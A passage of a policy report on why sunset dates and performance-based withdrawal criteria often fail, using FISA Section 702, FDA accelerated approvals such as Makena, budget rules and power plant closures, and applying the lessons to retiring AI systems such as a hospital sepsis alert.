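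By early December, Congress still hadn't renewed Section 702, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Supporters wanted to attach the renewal to the annual defense bill. In *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, Baratta (2026) objects that this would extend the program just before a new Democratic majority takes office and probably reforms it. More than 25 civil society groups also opposed the plan because it would avoid a proper debate. If the plan succeeds, Congress will renew the program without the review that an end date is supposed to force.

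Earlier deadlines did produce some reform. When Congress renewed Section 702 in 2024, it wrote into law the FBI's procedures for approving searches for Americans' information in the collected data. These searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. The approaching deadline may have encouraged the FBI to improve its practices, as supporters of forced review would predict. But the court and critics were also pressing the FBI, and these numbers don't show how much each pressure contributed to the decline.

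### A date without a cutoff of money

The weakest federal end dates are in laws that authorize spending. Congress normally authorizes a program in one law, often only up to a certain year, and provides the money each year through a separate appropriation. House and Senate rules discourage appropriations for programs whose authorization has expired, but both chambers regularly set those rules aside. The appropriation alone is enough for the agency to keep spending legally.

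The Congressional Budget Office linked about $516 billion of appropriations for fiscal year 2024 to expired authorizations. The largest item was medical care for veterans, whose authorization ran out in 1998. Congress does not want to close veterans' hospitals, and it has had little reason to spend time renewing the authorization when it can appropriate the money without it.

Not all of this counts as ignored withdrawal criteria, because many of the expired provisions only limited how much Congress planned to spend up to a certain year, and the laws that created the programs are permanent. But the dates were supposed to make Congress review each program again, and they have not done so for programs that receive hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

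What continued in each case depended on what the date cut off.

| End date | What stopped | What carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban, 2004 | The whole ban | Nothing |
| Three surveillance powers, 2020 | Their use in most new investigations | Their use in investigations already under way |
| Texas Lottery Commission, 2025 | The agency | The lottery, under another department |
| Section 702, June 2026 | The authority for new yearly approvals | Collection under the existing approval |
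| Expired spending authorizations | The authorization | The program and its funding |

An AI system could fall into either of the last two rows. If a city's permission to use a camera system expires but its contract with the vendor runs for another year, the cameras will probably stay on for that year. If the council also keeps budgeting for them, they may stay on indefinitely. The expiry date would have more effect if the same rule ended the payments.

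### Clauses adopted to win votes

Legislators often add a sunset clause because it helps a bill pass, whether or not they want the law to end. Opponents may accept a law for five years that they would have fought if it were permanent. Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel examined 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress and found that 13% of those with a time limit became law, compared with 5% of permanent ones. Some of this gap may come from the kinds of bills that carry time limits. Using a model to try to account for such differences, they estimated that a sunset clause raised a bill's chance of passing by about 60%.

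*Sunsets Are for Suckers* (Underhill and Ayres, 2022) reports an experiment on whether sunset clauses change people's minds. In 2019, the researchers recruited 1,639 US adults online and gave each one a proposed law to read, on either drug overdoses or Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. The proposal was liberal, conservative or neutral. In one version the law was permanent, in another it would expire after five years unless Congress renewed it, and in a third it would expire unless the federal health department certified that it had worked.

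Neither kind of sunset clause raised support overall. Both raised support for the conservative laws, mainly because liberals became more willing to accept them, but conservatives didn't become more willing to accept liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises.

The partisan result may not last. The study took place under a Republican president, and the sample had more liberals than conservatives. The sample was also too small to give firm results for each group. The participants were members of the public, and experienced legislators might be harder to persuade.

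People who read a law with either kind of clause thought Congress was less likely to keep it if it proved ineffective. The plain end date also made them more confident that the law would work, although the policy was the same. They trusted the clause to protect against failure more than the record of renewals justifies.

A sponsor can take advantage of people's trust that a sunset clause will take effect. The US tax cuts of 2017 included 23 sections on individual income tax that were due to expire at the end of 2025. The end dates helped bring the projected cost down to $1.5 trillion, from $2.2 trillion without them. Critics said at the time that a later Congress would probably extend the cuts, and in July 2025 Congress made most of them permanent. Letting them expire on schedule would have raised taxes for millions of people.

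A mayor seeking council approval for a camera system could make the same calculation. Promising to end it after two years might win over a few doubtful members, and by then the police would be using it every day. In the experiment, a clause that required proof of success won no more support than one that only set an end date. The mayor would therefore gain few extra votes by promising an independent evaluation, even though an evaluation would make a failed system much easier to remove.

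## Who judges that the condition is met? Evidence from drug approvals and budget rules

Most proposed withdrawal criteria for AI depend on performance. Unlike a date, which anyone can check, performance has to be tested, and somebody has to decide what the result means. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced this problem since 1992, when it began letting companies sell some drugs before anyone had confirmed that they help patients.

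Under the accelerated approval program, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease on early evidence, such as how often tumors shrink. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or better. If the trial fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval, but the law doesn't require it to. By default, the drug stays on sale until the FDA withdraws the approval or the company gives it up. Each approval covers one use, and many drugs have several approved uses, so a drug often stays on the market for other uses after one approval is withdrawn.

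### Makena

Makena was an injection for pregnant women who had already had one premature baby. The FDA approved it in February 2011 because, in a trial, women who took it were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. That trial hadn't shown that their babies were healthier, so the company had to complete a larger one. The FDA withdrew the drug 12 years after approving it.

| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
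|---|---|---|
| Approval to failed trial result | February 2011 to March 2019 | 8 years |
| Failed result to proposed withdrawal | March 2019 to October 2020 | 19 months |
| Proposal to agreement to hold a hearing | October 2020 to August 2021 | 10 months |
| Agreement to the hearing itself | August 2021 to October 2022 | 14 months |
| Hearing to withdrawal | October 2022 to April 2023 | 6 months |

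Most of the delay occurred before there were any results to dispute. Brennan (2019), in *Makena Withdrawal?*, reports that the FDA expected two follow-up studies by 2016 and 2018, then extended both deadlines by two years. AMAG Pharmaceuticals, which then owned Makena, sold about $970 million of it from 2015 to 2017. The company had little financial reason to hurry, though this doesn't prove that it delayed the studies deliberately.

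Selling the drug may also have made it harder to test. Most of the trial's 1,708 participants came from outside the United States, many from Russia and Ukraine. At the 2022 hearing, the patient representative on the FDA's advisory panel said that if Makena had been on the market, she would have found a way to get it rather than join a trial where she might get a placebo.

The trial clearly showed no benefit from Makena. AMAG Pharmaceuticals (2019) announced that 11.0% of women on the drug had given birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% on placebo, and the babies were no healthier. In October 2019, an advisory panel voted 9 to 7 to recommend withdrawal, but the FDA's drug center did not propose it until almost a year later.

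Covis, which had by then bought AMAG, agreed that the trial hadn't confirmed a benefit but objected that it had enrolled women at lower risk than those in the original study. Covis reanalyzed data from 87 of the 1,708 participants, using a new measure of how long their pregnancies lasted, and reported a benefit. It proposed selling Makena to this narrower group while it ran another trial. FDA staff replied that Covis had devised the analysis after seeing the data, and that the new measure would count a stillbirth the same as a live birth. Covis itself called the analysis "hypothesis generating", according to the FDA's account of the dispute, *Presiding Officer’s Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023).

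Accelerated approval requires evidence of a benefit, so the lack of such evidence was a reason to withdraw Makena. Some members of the 2022 panel pointed out that nobody had proved the drug useless, and one said they were "back to square zero", as if nobody had studied it. The panel voted 14 to 1 against leaving it on the market during another trial. If the rule had required proof that Makena didn't work, Covis would have had a much better case.

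Covis then offered to withdraw the drug voluntarily if current patients could finish their 21-week courses, according to Fierce Pharma's *Covis finally pulls preterm birth drug Makena after 12-year accelerated approval odyssey*. The FDA refused, as reported by RAPS, a professional society for people who work in drug regulation. The FDA (2023) ended the approval of Makena and its generic versions on April 6, 2023. Many doctors had stopped using the treatment before then. By the company's own figures, use had fallen 45% since the trial's publication, so more than half of it had continued.

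### How often a failed trial leads to withdrawal

The most direct evidence is about cancer drugs. Gyawali, Rome and Kesselheim (2021), in *Regulatory and clinical consequences of negative confirmatory trials*, found 18 approved uses for which the confirmatory trial had failed or the company had never finished it. By July 2021, companies had voluntarily withdrawn 11 of these and the FDA had revoked one, leaving six still approved. Among those withdrawn, the median time from news of the failed or unfinished trial to withdrawal was 1.6 years, and the longest was almost four.

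That comes to 12 out of 18, or 67%, but two of the 12 had unfinished trials and were in the sample only because the companies had withdrawn them. Without those two, 10 of 16 failed trials led to withdrawal, or 63%. The study does not count unfinished trials that did not lead to withdrawal.

*Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* (Tibau, Cliff and colleagues, 2025), a larger and more recent study, followed 167 cancer uses granted accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022. By August 2024, the FDA had given 102 regular approval, 31 had been withdrawn, and 34 were still awaiting a decision. The 19% withdrawn doesn't measure how often the criterion was honored, because most of the other drugs hadn't failed. Nine of the 31 withdrawals happened because confirmatory data were missing, so an unfinished test can end an approval, though it often doesn't.

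Two of the six uses that kept their approval after a failed trial in Gyawali and colleagues' study were given regular approval. In its trial, Avastin for a type of brain cancer improved neither survival, the main measure, nor quality of life. The FDA approved it because it delayed the cancer's growth, a secondary measure. Opdivo for melanoma was approved because it had succeeded in other trials. The Opdivo decision is easier to defend because evidence from a different trial can show that the first result was misleading, whereas for Avastin the FDA changed which result from the same trial counted.

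Companies probably gave up so many approved uses voluntarily because their drugs usually had others. Only two of the drugs in the study that lost an approval left the market. Makena had a single approved use, so its owner stood to lose the whole product and fought for two and a half years. This can't be the whole explanation, because Avastin's maker also fought to keep its approval for breast cancer, although the drug had several other uses.

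Outside cancer, withdrawal has been rarer. *US Food and Drug Administration Accelerated Approval Program for Nononcology Drug Indications*, which covers 57 uses approved from 1992 to 2018, found that one in five confirmatory trials did not meet the FDA's requirements. Only one use was withdrawn for lack of proven efficacy, more than 11 years after approval.

### What changed in 2022

In December 2022, Congress tried to speed up the trials and the withdrawals. The FDA can now require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before approval. It can also set conditions such as enrollment targets and a completion date, according to RAPS. To withdraw a drug, the agency no longer has to hold a hearing like Makena's. The company gets an explanation, a meeting, a written appeal and a public comment period, and it can ask for an advisory panel only if none has already considered the question.

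Starting the trial early seems to speed up withdrawal. Among the withdrawn cancer uses that Tibau and colleagues studied, the median time from approval to withdrawal was 3.8 years if the trial was under way at approval and 7.3 years if it wasn't. But Makena's trial started more than a year before approval, and its last patient wasn't seen until 2018. Enrollment targets may therefore matter as much as an early start.

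Companies have responded to the new rule. Pink Sheet's *US FDA Has History Of Pushing Sponsors On Confirmatory Trials … Sometimes* reports that 10 of the 11 new drugs given accelerated approval in 2023 had confirmatory trials under way or finished, compared with 75% of the older cancer approvals that Tibau and colleagues examined.

The first drug to go through the new withdrawal process was Pepaxto, for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. *FDA Flexes its New FDORA Muscles in Withdrawing an Accelerated Approval* (Tobolowsky and Butler, 2024) puts the time from proposal to withdrawal at about 7 months, compared with 30 for Makena. But an advisory panel had voted 14 to 2 against Pepaxto ten months before the proposal, so withdrawal came 17 months after the vote. A faster procedure doesn't shorten the time a regulator takes to decide whether to start it.

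The latest case, Zepzelca, went faster. The drug had accelerated approval for patients whose small cell lung cancer had grown during or after chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026), in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer*, reports that the maker announced the failed trial on June 12, 2026. Patients on Zepzelca alone had survived a median of 8.7 months, compared with 10.7 on standard chemotherapy. The maker didn't contest the result, and the FDA withdrew approval for that use on September 30. The company kept a separate approval for the same drug, so it had less to lose than Makena's owner.

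Withdrawals in general also seem to have become faster. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval*, found that the median time from approval to withdrawal fell from 9.5 years in 1992–2013 to 3.2 years in 2014–2024. Part of the drop may be an artifact, since a drug approved in 2020 can't yet have taken nine years to be withdrawn.

Late trials remain common. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, 18 of 67 cancer drugs still awaiting confirmation in the United States had passed the deadline for their trials. Safety studies that the FDA orders after approving a drug also run late. Hilzenrath (2026), in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years*, describes Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases that the FDA approved in 2021 on condition that its maker ran such a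 study. By late 2025, the study had enrolled 21 of a planned 300 patients. Meanwhile, the FDA had identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug may have caused, one of the risks the study was supposed to measure.

Delay has drawbacks, but so would a stricter system. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) estimates that from 2012 to 2020, about 30,000 patients on Medicare, the public health insurance program for older Americans, received cancer drugs for uses that were later withdrawn. They were 17% of those who got early access. About 80% received drugs for uses that the FDA later confirmed, though many of those drugs had not been shown to lengthen life.

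### Medicare's fee formula

Budget rules can have the opposite default. In 1997 Congress adopted a formula called the Sustainable Growth Rate to limit what Medicare spends on doctors. Each year, the agency that runs Medicare compared this spending with a target that grew roughly in line with the economy. If spending exceeded the target, the formula required a cut in fees for every doctor. Congress can ignore an expired spending authorization, but it had to pass a law to stop this cut.

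The formula cut fees by about 5% in 2002. Congress blocked or reversed every later cut with 17 short-term laws before repealing the formula. Several of these laws left the target unchanged, so the same overspending still had to be recovered the next year. The scheduled cut therefore grew from about 5% for 2007 to 10% for 2008 and 21% for 2010, which gave Congress a stronger reason to block it each time.

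Nobody seriously disputed that spending was over the target. The problem was the penalty, which cut pay equally for doctors who ordered fewer tests and those who ordered more, and so gave individual doctors no reason to economize. Patients also had reason to side with the doctors, because a doctor facing a 21% cut might stop seeing people on Medicare. In March 2015, with another cut of that size due, the House voted 392 to 37 to repeal the formula, and the Senate did the same in April, 92 to 8.

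### Deficit targets and the cuts of 2013

The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act of 1985 set a falling limit on the federal deficit that was supposed to reach zero in 1991. If forecasts showed the deficit more than $10 billion over the limit, automatic spending cuts would follow. The first cut, $11.7 billion, took effect in March 1986.

Congress had given the final calculation to the comptroller general, who heads the government's audit office. The Supreme Court struck this down in July 1986 because Congress could remove the comptroller general from office. In a 1987 law, Congress gave the job to the White House budget office and postponed the zero-deficit target to 1993. The law also raised the deficit limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion.

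The budget office worked for a president who would have to defend the cuts, and whether cuts were required depended on its forecast rather than the actual deficit. An optimistic forecast could therefore avoid a cut, and nobody had to make up the difference later. Congress also moved spending between fiscal years. It once shifted a military payday by a few days so that the cost fell in a year the test no longer covered. The deficit limit for 1990 was $100 billion, but the actual deficit was $221 billion.

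By late 1990, even the official forecasts put the deficit so far over the limit that the law required cuts of more than $80 billion, about a third of the spending in the programs it covered. Congress and President George H. W. Bush replaced the deficit targets with caps on spending and a rule that new tax cuts or benefits had to be offset elsewhere in the budget.

The Budget Control Act of 2011 worked differently. A committee of six Republicans and six Democrats had to find savings, and automatic cuts would begin if Congress didn't enact at least $1.2 trillion worth over ten years. The cuts were meant to be unpleasant enough to both parties that they would make a deal. The committee gave up in November 2011. Congress later postponed the cuts by two months, but they took effect on March 1, 2013.

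| Rule | Who measured | Size of the cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare formula | The Medicare agency, from past spending | 21% of doctors' fees by 2015 | Congress blocked it for 12 years, then repealed it |
| Deficit targets | The White House budget office, from forecasts | About a third of covered spending in 1990 | Congress raised the limits, then replaced them |
| Budget Control Act | Nobody had to forecast, because either Congress enacted the savings or it didn't | $85 billion in 2013, about 5% of most domestic programs and 8% of defense | The cuts took effect, and Congress later softened them |

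Stopping any of these cuts required a law passed by both chambers and signed by the president, but politicians were more willing to stop some than others. Almost everyone in Congress wanted to protect doctors' fees. In 2013, neither party could stop the automatic cuts alone. Many Republicans wanted to replace them with other spending cuts, while Democrats wanted any replacement to include higher taxes.

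The size of the cut also mattered. When unpaid leave for air traffic controllers delayed flights in April 2013, Congress passed a fix within a week, and in December it eased the spending limits for the next two years. But it left a 2% cut to Medicare payments in place. Doctors had avoided cuts of up to 27% for a decade, but they have been subject to the 2% cut ever since, apart from a pause during the pandemic.

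### How an AI performance threshold would fail

In these cases, conditions set in advance failed in four ways: nobody ran the test, somebody disputed the result, somebody changed the threshold, or the consequence was too severe to impose. All four failures could happen with AI systems, and some are more likely with AI than with drugs.

The biggest risk is probably that nobody runs the test. The FDA at least keeps a public database that shows which studies are late. If the hypothetical hospital stops counting the sepsis cases its alert misses, no outsider will notice, because the hospital holds the records and would have to pay somebody to search them for missed cases. The test also gets harder to run once the system is in use, as may have happened with Makena. After every ward has relied on the alert for two years, nobody can easily say how many cases the nurses would have caught without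 it. The rule should therefore require the hospital to start measuring before it switches the alert on, and to treat a missing result as a failing one.

The operator can sometimes do the measuring itself. AMAG ran the trial that led to the withdrawal of its own drug, Makena, and announced the result itself. It had little room to influence that result, because the trial compared Makena with a placebo, neither patients nor doctors knew who was getting which, and the main measures were fixed in advance. A hospital that chooses its definition of sepsis after seeing the figures has much more room to influence the result.

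Disputes over the result will be most common when performance is close to the threshold, because a small shortfall can take years to confirm. At 200 sepsis cases a quarter, it would take about 3,300 cases, or four years, to distinguish reliably between an alert that catches 68% of cases and one that catches the required 70%. Detecting a drop to 60% would take only about 140 cases, or less than one quarter.

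An AI vendor can also argue, as Covis could not, that its product has changed since it failed. Makena was the same drug in 2019 as in 2011, so the failed trial tested what patients were still taking. If the alert fails in the spring and the vendor installs a new version in June, the vendor can say that the result no longer applies. That may well be true, and the new version may be better. But under a rule that requires two bad quarters in a row, a vendor that updates the model every quarter could restart the count each time and never fail. The rule can prevent this by applying to the hospital's use of the alert regardless of version, so that a failing quarter still counts until the new version has passed one.

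A threshold is easiest to change when the people bound by it also control its wording or its inputs. Anthropic rewrote its capability thresholds after finding them hard to apply, and Congress raised its own deficit limits. A threshold based on a vendor's tests before installation would also have the same weakness as the deficit forecasts, because the alert could do well in the tests and badly on the wards. The hospital's own figures from actual patients are harder to skew in the alert's favor.

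For any widely used system, the consequence set in advance may be too severe to carry out. As the hospital comes to depend on its alert, switching it off becomes more like the 21% fee cut, and the board will look for a way to avoid it. A smaller automatic step is easier to carry out. The FDA withdraws approval for single uses of a drug, and a hospital could similarly turn off its alert in the wards where it performs worst or stop adding new wards. But an operator may stop at the smaller step, so the rule should also limit how long the alert can keep failing before the hospital has to switch it off everywhere.

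## What does switching off cost, and who pays? Evidence from decommissioning

An operator can agree that its system should be withdrawn and still keep it running because no replacement is ready. On the inertia view, operators will miss almost any end date for this reason once enough people depend on the system. Power plants are a good test of that claim because their owners announce closing dates years ahead, anyone can see whether a plant has closed, and millions of people use their electricity.

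### Germany's last reactors

Germany set limits on its nuclear reactors in 2002 and changed them three times. The 2002 law capped how much more electricity each reactor could produce, which would have closed the last one in about 2021. In 2010 Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. After the Fukushima disaster in Japan a few months later, the same government reversed the extension. Eight of the 17 reactors lost their permission to run in 2011, and parliament gave the other nine fixed closing dates between 2015 and the end of 2022.

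Six of those nine closed on time or early. The last three were due to close on December 31, 2022, during the gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Parliament extended their deadline to April 15, 2023. They closed that day, 105 days late, although polls found that most Germans wanted to keep them.

Nuclear plants supplied about 6% of Germany's electricity in 2022, down from about 22% in 2010, because the staggered closure dates had spread the loss over a decade in which wind and solar power grew. Germany also had coal plants in reserve, which it brought back in 2022 as a polluting but workable substitute.

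The extension also had a physical limit. The law barred the operators from loading new fuel, so the reactors were already running down. One party in the governing coalition wanted to buy more fuel and keep the reactors running, but the Greens, a coalition partner that had campaigned against nuclear power for decades, refused.

After changing the shutdown dates, the government agreed in 2021 to pay four utilities about €2.4 billion, partly for investments they had made because of the 2010 extension. Granting an extension and later cancelling it can therefore cost more than never granting it.

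### Diablo Canyon

California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant also had closing dates. In 2016 its owner, Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E), agreed with environmental and labor groups to retire one reactor in November 2024 and the other in August 2025, according to World Nuclear News' *Diablo Canyon receives licence renewals*. That left eight years to find other sources of power. In 2021 the state ordered its power companies to add 11,500 megawatts of new capacity, partly to replace the plant.

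The new capacity didn't come soon enough. Heat waves strained the grid in 2020 and 2021, according to a news story on ArcaMax. In September 2022, with demand at a record high, the state passed a law to keep both reactors running until 2030. It also approved a $1.4 billion loan to PG&E for upgrades and relicensing. Governor Gavin Newsom, once a leading advocate of closure, now said the state needed the plant to prevent blackouts (Fortune, 2023).

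Diablo Canyon supplied about 10% of California's electricity in 2024, according to the California Governor's Office (2026). Germany's last three reactors supplied about 6% of Germany's, so size probably doesn't explain why one government closed its plants and the other didn't. Spare capacity when the grid is under most strain seems to matter more. In California, that is on hot evenings, when solar output fades and air conditioners are still running, and in 2022 the state had little else to turn on. An operator may therefore be unable to shut down on schedule even with a substitute that covers an average day.

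Diablo Canyon's next closing date, 2030, already looks uncertain. In April 2026 the federal regulator renewed the plant's two licenses to 2044 and 2045, although the state legislature would have to approve any operation after 2030 (Nuclear News, *NRC approves Diablo Canyon license renewal, extension*, 2026). *The Economics of Continued Operation of the Diablo Canyon Nuclear Power Plant* (Parsons, 2026), an MIT commentary published the same month, examined the costs and benefits of running it to 2045. PG&E will reach 2030 with the upgrades paid for and valid licenses, which makes another extension cheaper than the last one. Germany's ban on new fuel, by contrast, made an extension there more expensive.

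### Coal plants ordered to stay open

Since May 2025 the US Energy Department has stopped seven old power plants from closing. It relies on section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which allows it to order plants to run in an emergency, and it renews the orders about every 90 days. Six of the plants burn coal and have nine generating units between them, and the seventh burns oil and gas.

The first was the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan. Michigan Public's *Feds' order to halt closure of aging Michigan coal plant is illegal* (2026) reports that the order came a week before the owner, Consumers Energy, planned to close it. The state and the regional grid operator had approved the closure, and the company had found a gas plant to replace the power. The Michigan Attorney General told the department in a legal filing that the plan would increase the company's capacity at a lower overall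 cost, and that the grid operator had found that closure wouldn't harm reliability.

Campbell therefore had a substitute but still missed its retirement date. Its owner was ready to honor the date, but a more powerful body overruled it. Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a meeting in January 2026 that "the goal is to stop the political closure of coal plants", according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. POWER (2026) notes that grid operators had not asked for the orders that delayed these retirements.

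The Department of Energy argues that the country is short of reliable power. Some grid experts partly agree. John Moura of NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, told Utility Dive that the orders were a blunt instrument but had helped, especially last winter. The department's *Energy Secretary Prevents Shutdown of Coal-Fired Power Generation in Florida* (2026) cites one unit at the Stanton plant, which generated 66,230 megawatt-hours during a week of winter storms, or nearly 400 megawatts on average. But the storms came four months before the unit was due to stop, so this output shows that the unit was useful but doesn't establish that Florida would have run short without it.

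Several of the other plants have contributed little. Kempe tracks each one in *Trump’s DOE keeps forcing coal plants to stay open. Here’s the latest*.

| Plant | First order | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|
| Campbell, Michigan | May 2025 | Seven orders so far |
| Eddystone, Pennsylvania (oil and gas) | May 2025 | Runs infrequently, though its owner says it has helped the grid |
| Schahfer, Indiana | December 2025 | One unit was already broken, and the plant went offline for repairs in February 2026 |
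| Culley, Indiana | December 2025 | The owner asked the department not to renew the order, and the department renewed it |
| Centralia, Washington | December 2025 | Sat idle for months while its owner sought tens of millions of dollars in costs |
| Craig, Colorado | December 2025 | Broke down that month, and two of the owners later asked the department to reconsider |
| Stanton, Florida | June 2026 | Order now runs to February 28, 2027 |

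Campbell burned nearly all of the coal used under the emergency orders by June 2026 (Feaster, 2026, *Cost of coal plant emergency orders already more than $300 million*). Argus Media found in federal data that even at Campbell, one of the three units consumed more electricity than it supplied in some months.

The count of seven leaves out plants whose owners chose to delay closure. The Energy Department says more than 17 gigawatts of coal capacity avoided closure in 2025, but POWER could attribute only about 4.4 gigawatts to the orders as of April 2026. Owners probably postponed closing much of the rest without an order. More than 20 coal units are due to retire before the end of Trump's term, starting in December 2026 with units in Colorado and Minnesota.

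### The bill for staying open

Estimates of the cost of keeping Campbell open past its planned closing date vary widely. In May 2026 a lawyer for Consumers Energy put the net cost at $43 million, according to Inside Climate News. In September, ABC News' *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open* (2026) reported $259 million from financial filings, and by November the company said it had spent more than $300 million. Some of these figures probably subtract what the plant earned by selling power and others don't. Closing the plant had been part of a plan to save customers $600 million through 2040.

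The Sierra Club, which is suing over the orders, put the total for all seven plants at about $430 million as of August 6, 2026. Customers have paid $25.6 million at Stanton alone, according to an Environmental Defense Fund estimate in *Trump Orders to Keep Florida Coal Plant Running Cost Ratepayers Millions* (Green, 2026).

Electricity customers will probably pay most of this money. Danis (2026) argues in *The Energy Department Is Trying to Rewrite the Federal Power Act* that customers across the Midwest will pay for Campbell even if a court overturns the orders. Consumers Energy went to court to protect its right to recover the costs from them. An operator that can pass on the cost of keeping a plant open has less reason to insist on closing it on schedule.

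Extensions also get more expensive with time. An owner that expects to close a plant puts off repairs, and if the plant then has to stay open, all the deferred repairs come due at once. A Sierra Club representative told Utility Dive that deferred maintenance could significantly raise the cost of the orders. Schahfer's owner estimates that repairing the broken unit and running the plant could cost more than $1 billion through 2027.

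In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled unanimously against the original Campbell order. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that the emergency power was "a narrow, last-resort backstop" and that there had been no emergency. The court warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions" (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

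The Michigan coal plant stayed open. On November 13, the Department of Energy issued a seventh order to keep it open, which runs to February 12, 2027 (Walton, 2026, *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant*). A group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full court to reconsider the ruling (Law360, *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*). The original order had expired more than a year before the court struck it down. When an authority can grant 90-day extensions and a lawsuit takes over a year, each extension can expire before a court rules it illegal.

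### Old government software

Government computer systems resemble AI systems more than power plants do, and agencies find them hard to retire even when nobody wants to keep them. In June 2019, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, named the ten federal systems most in need of replacement. By February 2025, agencies had replaced three of them. They planned to finish four more within a few years and two in five years or more, and had set no date for the last. According to FedScoop, the three completed projects were at the Small Business Administration, the Office of Personnel Management and the Defense Department.

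Agencies replaced three of the ten systems in five years and eight months, or about 6% a year. At that pace, replacing half of the systems would take 11 years. GAO had picked some of the hardest cases, so ordinary systems are probably replaced faster. But agencies also had a strong reason to act on these ten, because Congress's auditors had named them.

The agencies had planned poorly from the start. Brody's *GAO* reports that the ten systems were 8 to 51 years old in 2019, and that only two of the agencies had a plan that GAO considered complete. Three had no written plan. In July 2025 GAO published a new list, drawn from 69 systems that agencies had nominated. ExecutiveGov's *GAO Identifies 11 Most Critical Legacy Tech in Need of Modernization* reports that the list named 11 systems at 10 agencies, and that only three agencies had plans that followed good practice. FedManager's *GAO* says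 the systems were 23 to 59 years old.

These systems mostly had replacement schedules rather than withdrawal criteria, so they show how a missing substitute causes delay but not how often agencies break a binding date. Suppose an agency has promised to switch off its old benefits system on June 30, and in May the new system still miscalculates payments. The agency can run the old system for another year or stop paying benefits, so it runs the old system and sets a new retirement date. A larger penalty wouldn't change that, because no penalty can make the new system work by June.

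Each delay can make the next more likely. The agency maintains the old system with money that could have gone to the new one. The people who understand the old system retire, which makes it riskier to replace. The Education Department's system, for example, uses COBOL, a programming language that few workers still know. GAO warned, as quoted by MeriTalk, that a failed replacement project "would prolong the lifespan of increasingly vulnerable and obsolete systems".

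Giving the substitute its own, earlier deadline partly solves this. If the agency has to run its new system on a tenth of real cases by the previous June, it learns of the problem with a year to spare. Germany's staggered closure dates had a similar effect, because each closure tested whether the grid could manage with one fewer reactor before the next was due.

### Money set aside for closure

Taking apart a nuclear reactor costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and the owner has to pay when the plant no longer earns anything. US rules therefore require reactor owners to show that they will have the money. Most build up a trust fund while the plant runs, which they can spend only on decommissioning, and report on it to the federal regulator at least every two years.

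Suppose dismantling a reactor will cost $1 billion after 40 years, and the owner saves for it in a fund that earns 2% a year above inflation. The owner has to pay in about $16.6 million a year. When the reactor closes, the $1 billion doesn't have to come out of that year's budget, and the money is still there even if the owner has gone bankrupt.

The oil industry shows what can happen when too little money is set aside for decommissioning. Companies have often had to guarantee only a small part of the cost of plugging a well, and when they went bankrupt, the public became responsible for the wells. In 2021 Congress provided $4.7 billion to clean up abandoned wells.

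A fund fits a date trigger better than a condition trigger, because the condition may be met before the fund is full. If the hypothetical reactor had to close after 30 years because it failed a safety test, its fund would hold only about $670 million. The owner could then argue for ten more years of operation to cover the shortfall. Regulators can avoid this by requiring the full amount sooner, or by requiring a guarantee from another company for the shortfall.

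In 2017, Germany's nuclear companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund for storing their waste. In return, the state took over responsibility for storage, though the companies still have to dismantle their own plants. If storage costs more than expected, taxpayers will pay the difference.

Decommissioning funds don't cover replacing a plant's electricity, which needs its own plan and usually its own budget. PG&E's customers had paid into such a fund for decades, and in 2022 it could have covered much of the cost of dismantling Diablo Canyon. But the state's problem was supplying enough electricity on hot evenings, and the fund couldn't solve that.

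### What carries over to AI

A hospital can switch off a sepsis alert in a minute without a crew to dismantle anything, although some effects of the system may remain. It can also switch the alert back on. A reactor is almost impossible to restart once crews have begun cutting it up, so closing it is a bigger decision. Because withdrawing an AI system is easier to reverse, an operator can try it out first, for example by turning the alert off on one ward for a week each year and checking whether the nurses catch the same cases. But an easy restart also means that the operator may bring the system back after the first bad week.

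Substitutes for AI systems are also often easier to find. California needed years to build new power plants, but a company that drafts emails with a language model can usually switch to a competitor's model within days.

The old government systems are a better guide when an organization has reorganized its work around the AI. The benefits agency that had reassigned its caseworkers could stop its screening model in a minute, but hiring and training people to do the work could take a year. The remaining caseworkers may be out of practice. Other software may depend on the model's scores, and the contract may require the agency to keep paying for the model.

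The operator of an AI system can check whether it is more like Germany's reactors in 2023 or Diablo Canyon in 2022.

| Fact about the AI system | Easier to stop on its date | Likely to get an extension |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute | Has done the full job in a recent test | Exists only as a plan |
| Staff skills | People still do the task without the AI regularly | They have left or lost practice |
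| Busiest day | The substitute can cope | The substitute covers only an average day |
| Use of its output | A person reads it | Other software acts on it automatically |
| Cost of a late withdrawal | The operator pays | Customers or another department pay |
| Power to overrule | Nobody can order the operator to continue | A government or parent company can |

The sepsis alert falls mostly in the middle column if nurses keep checking for sepsis themselves, and the benefits model falls mostly in the right-hand column.

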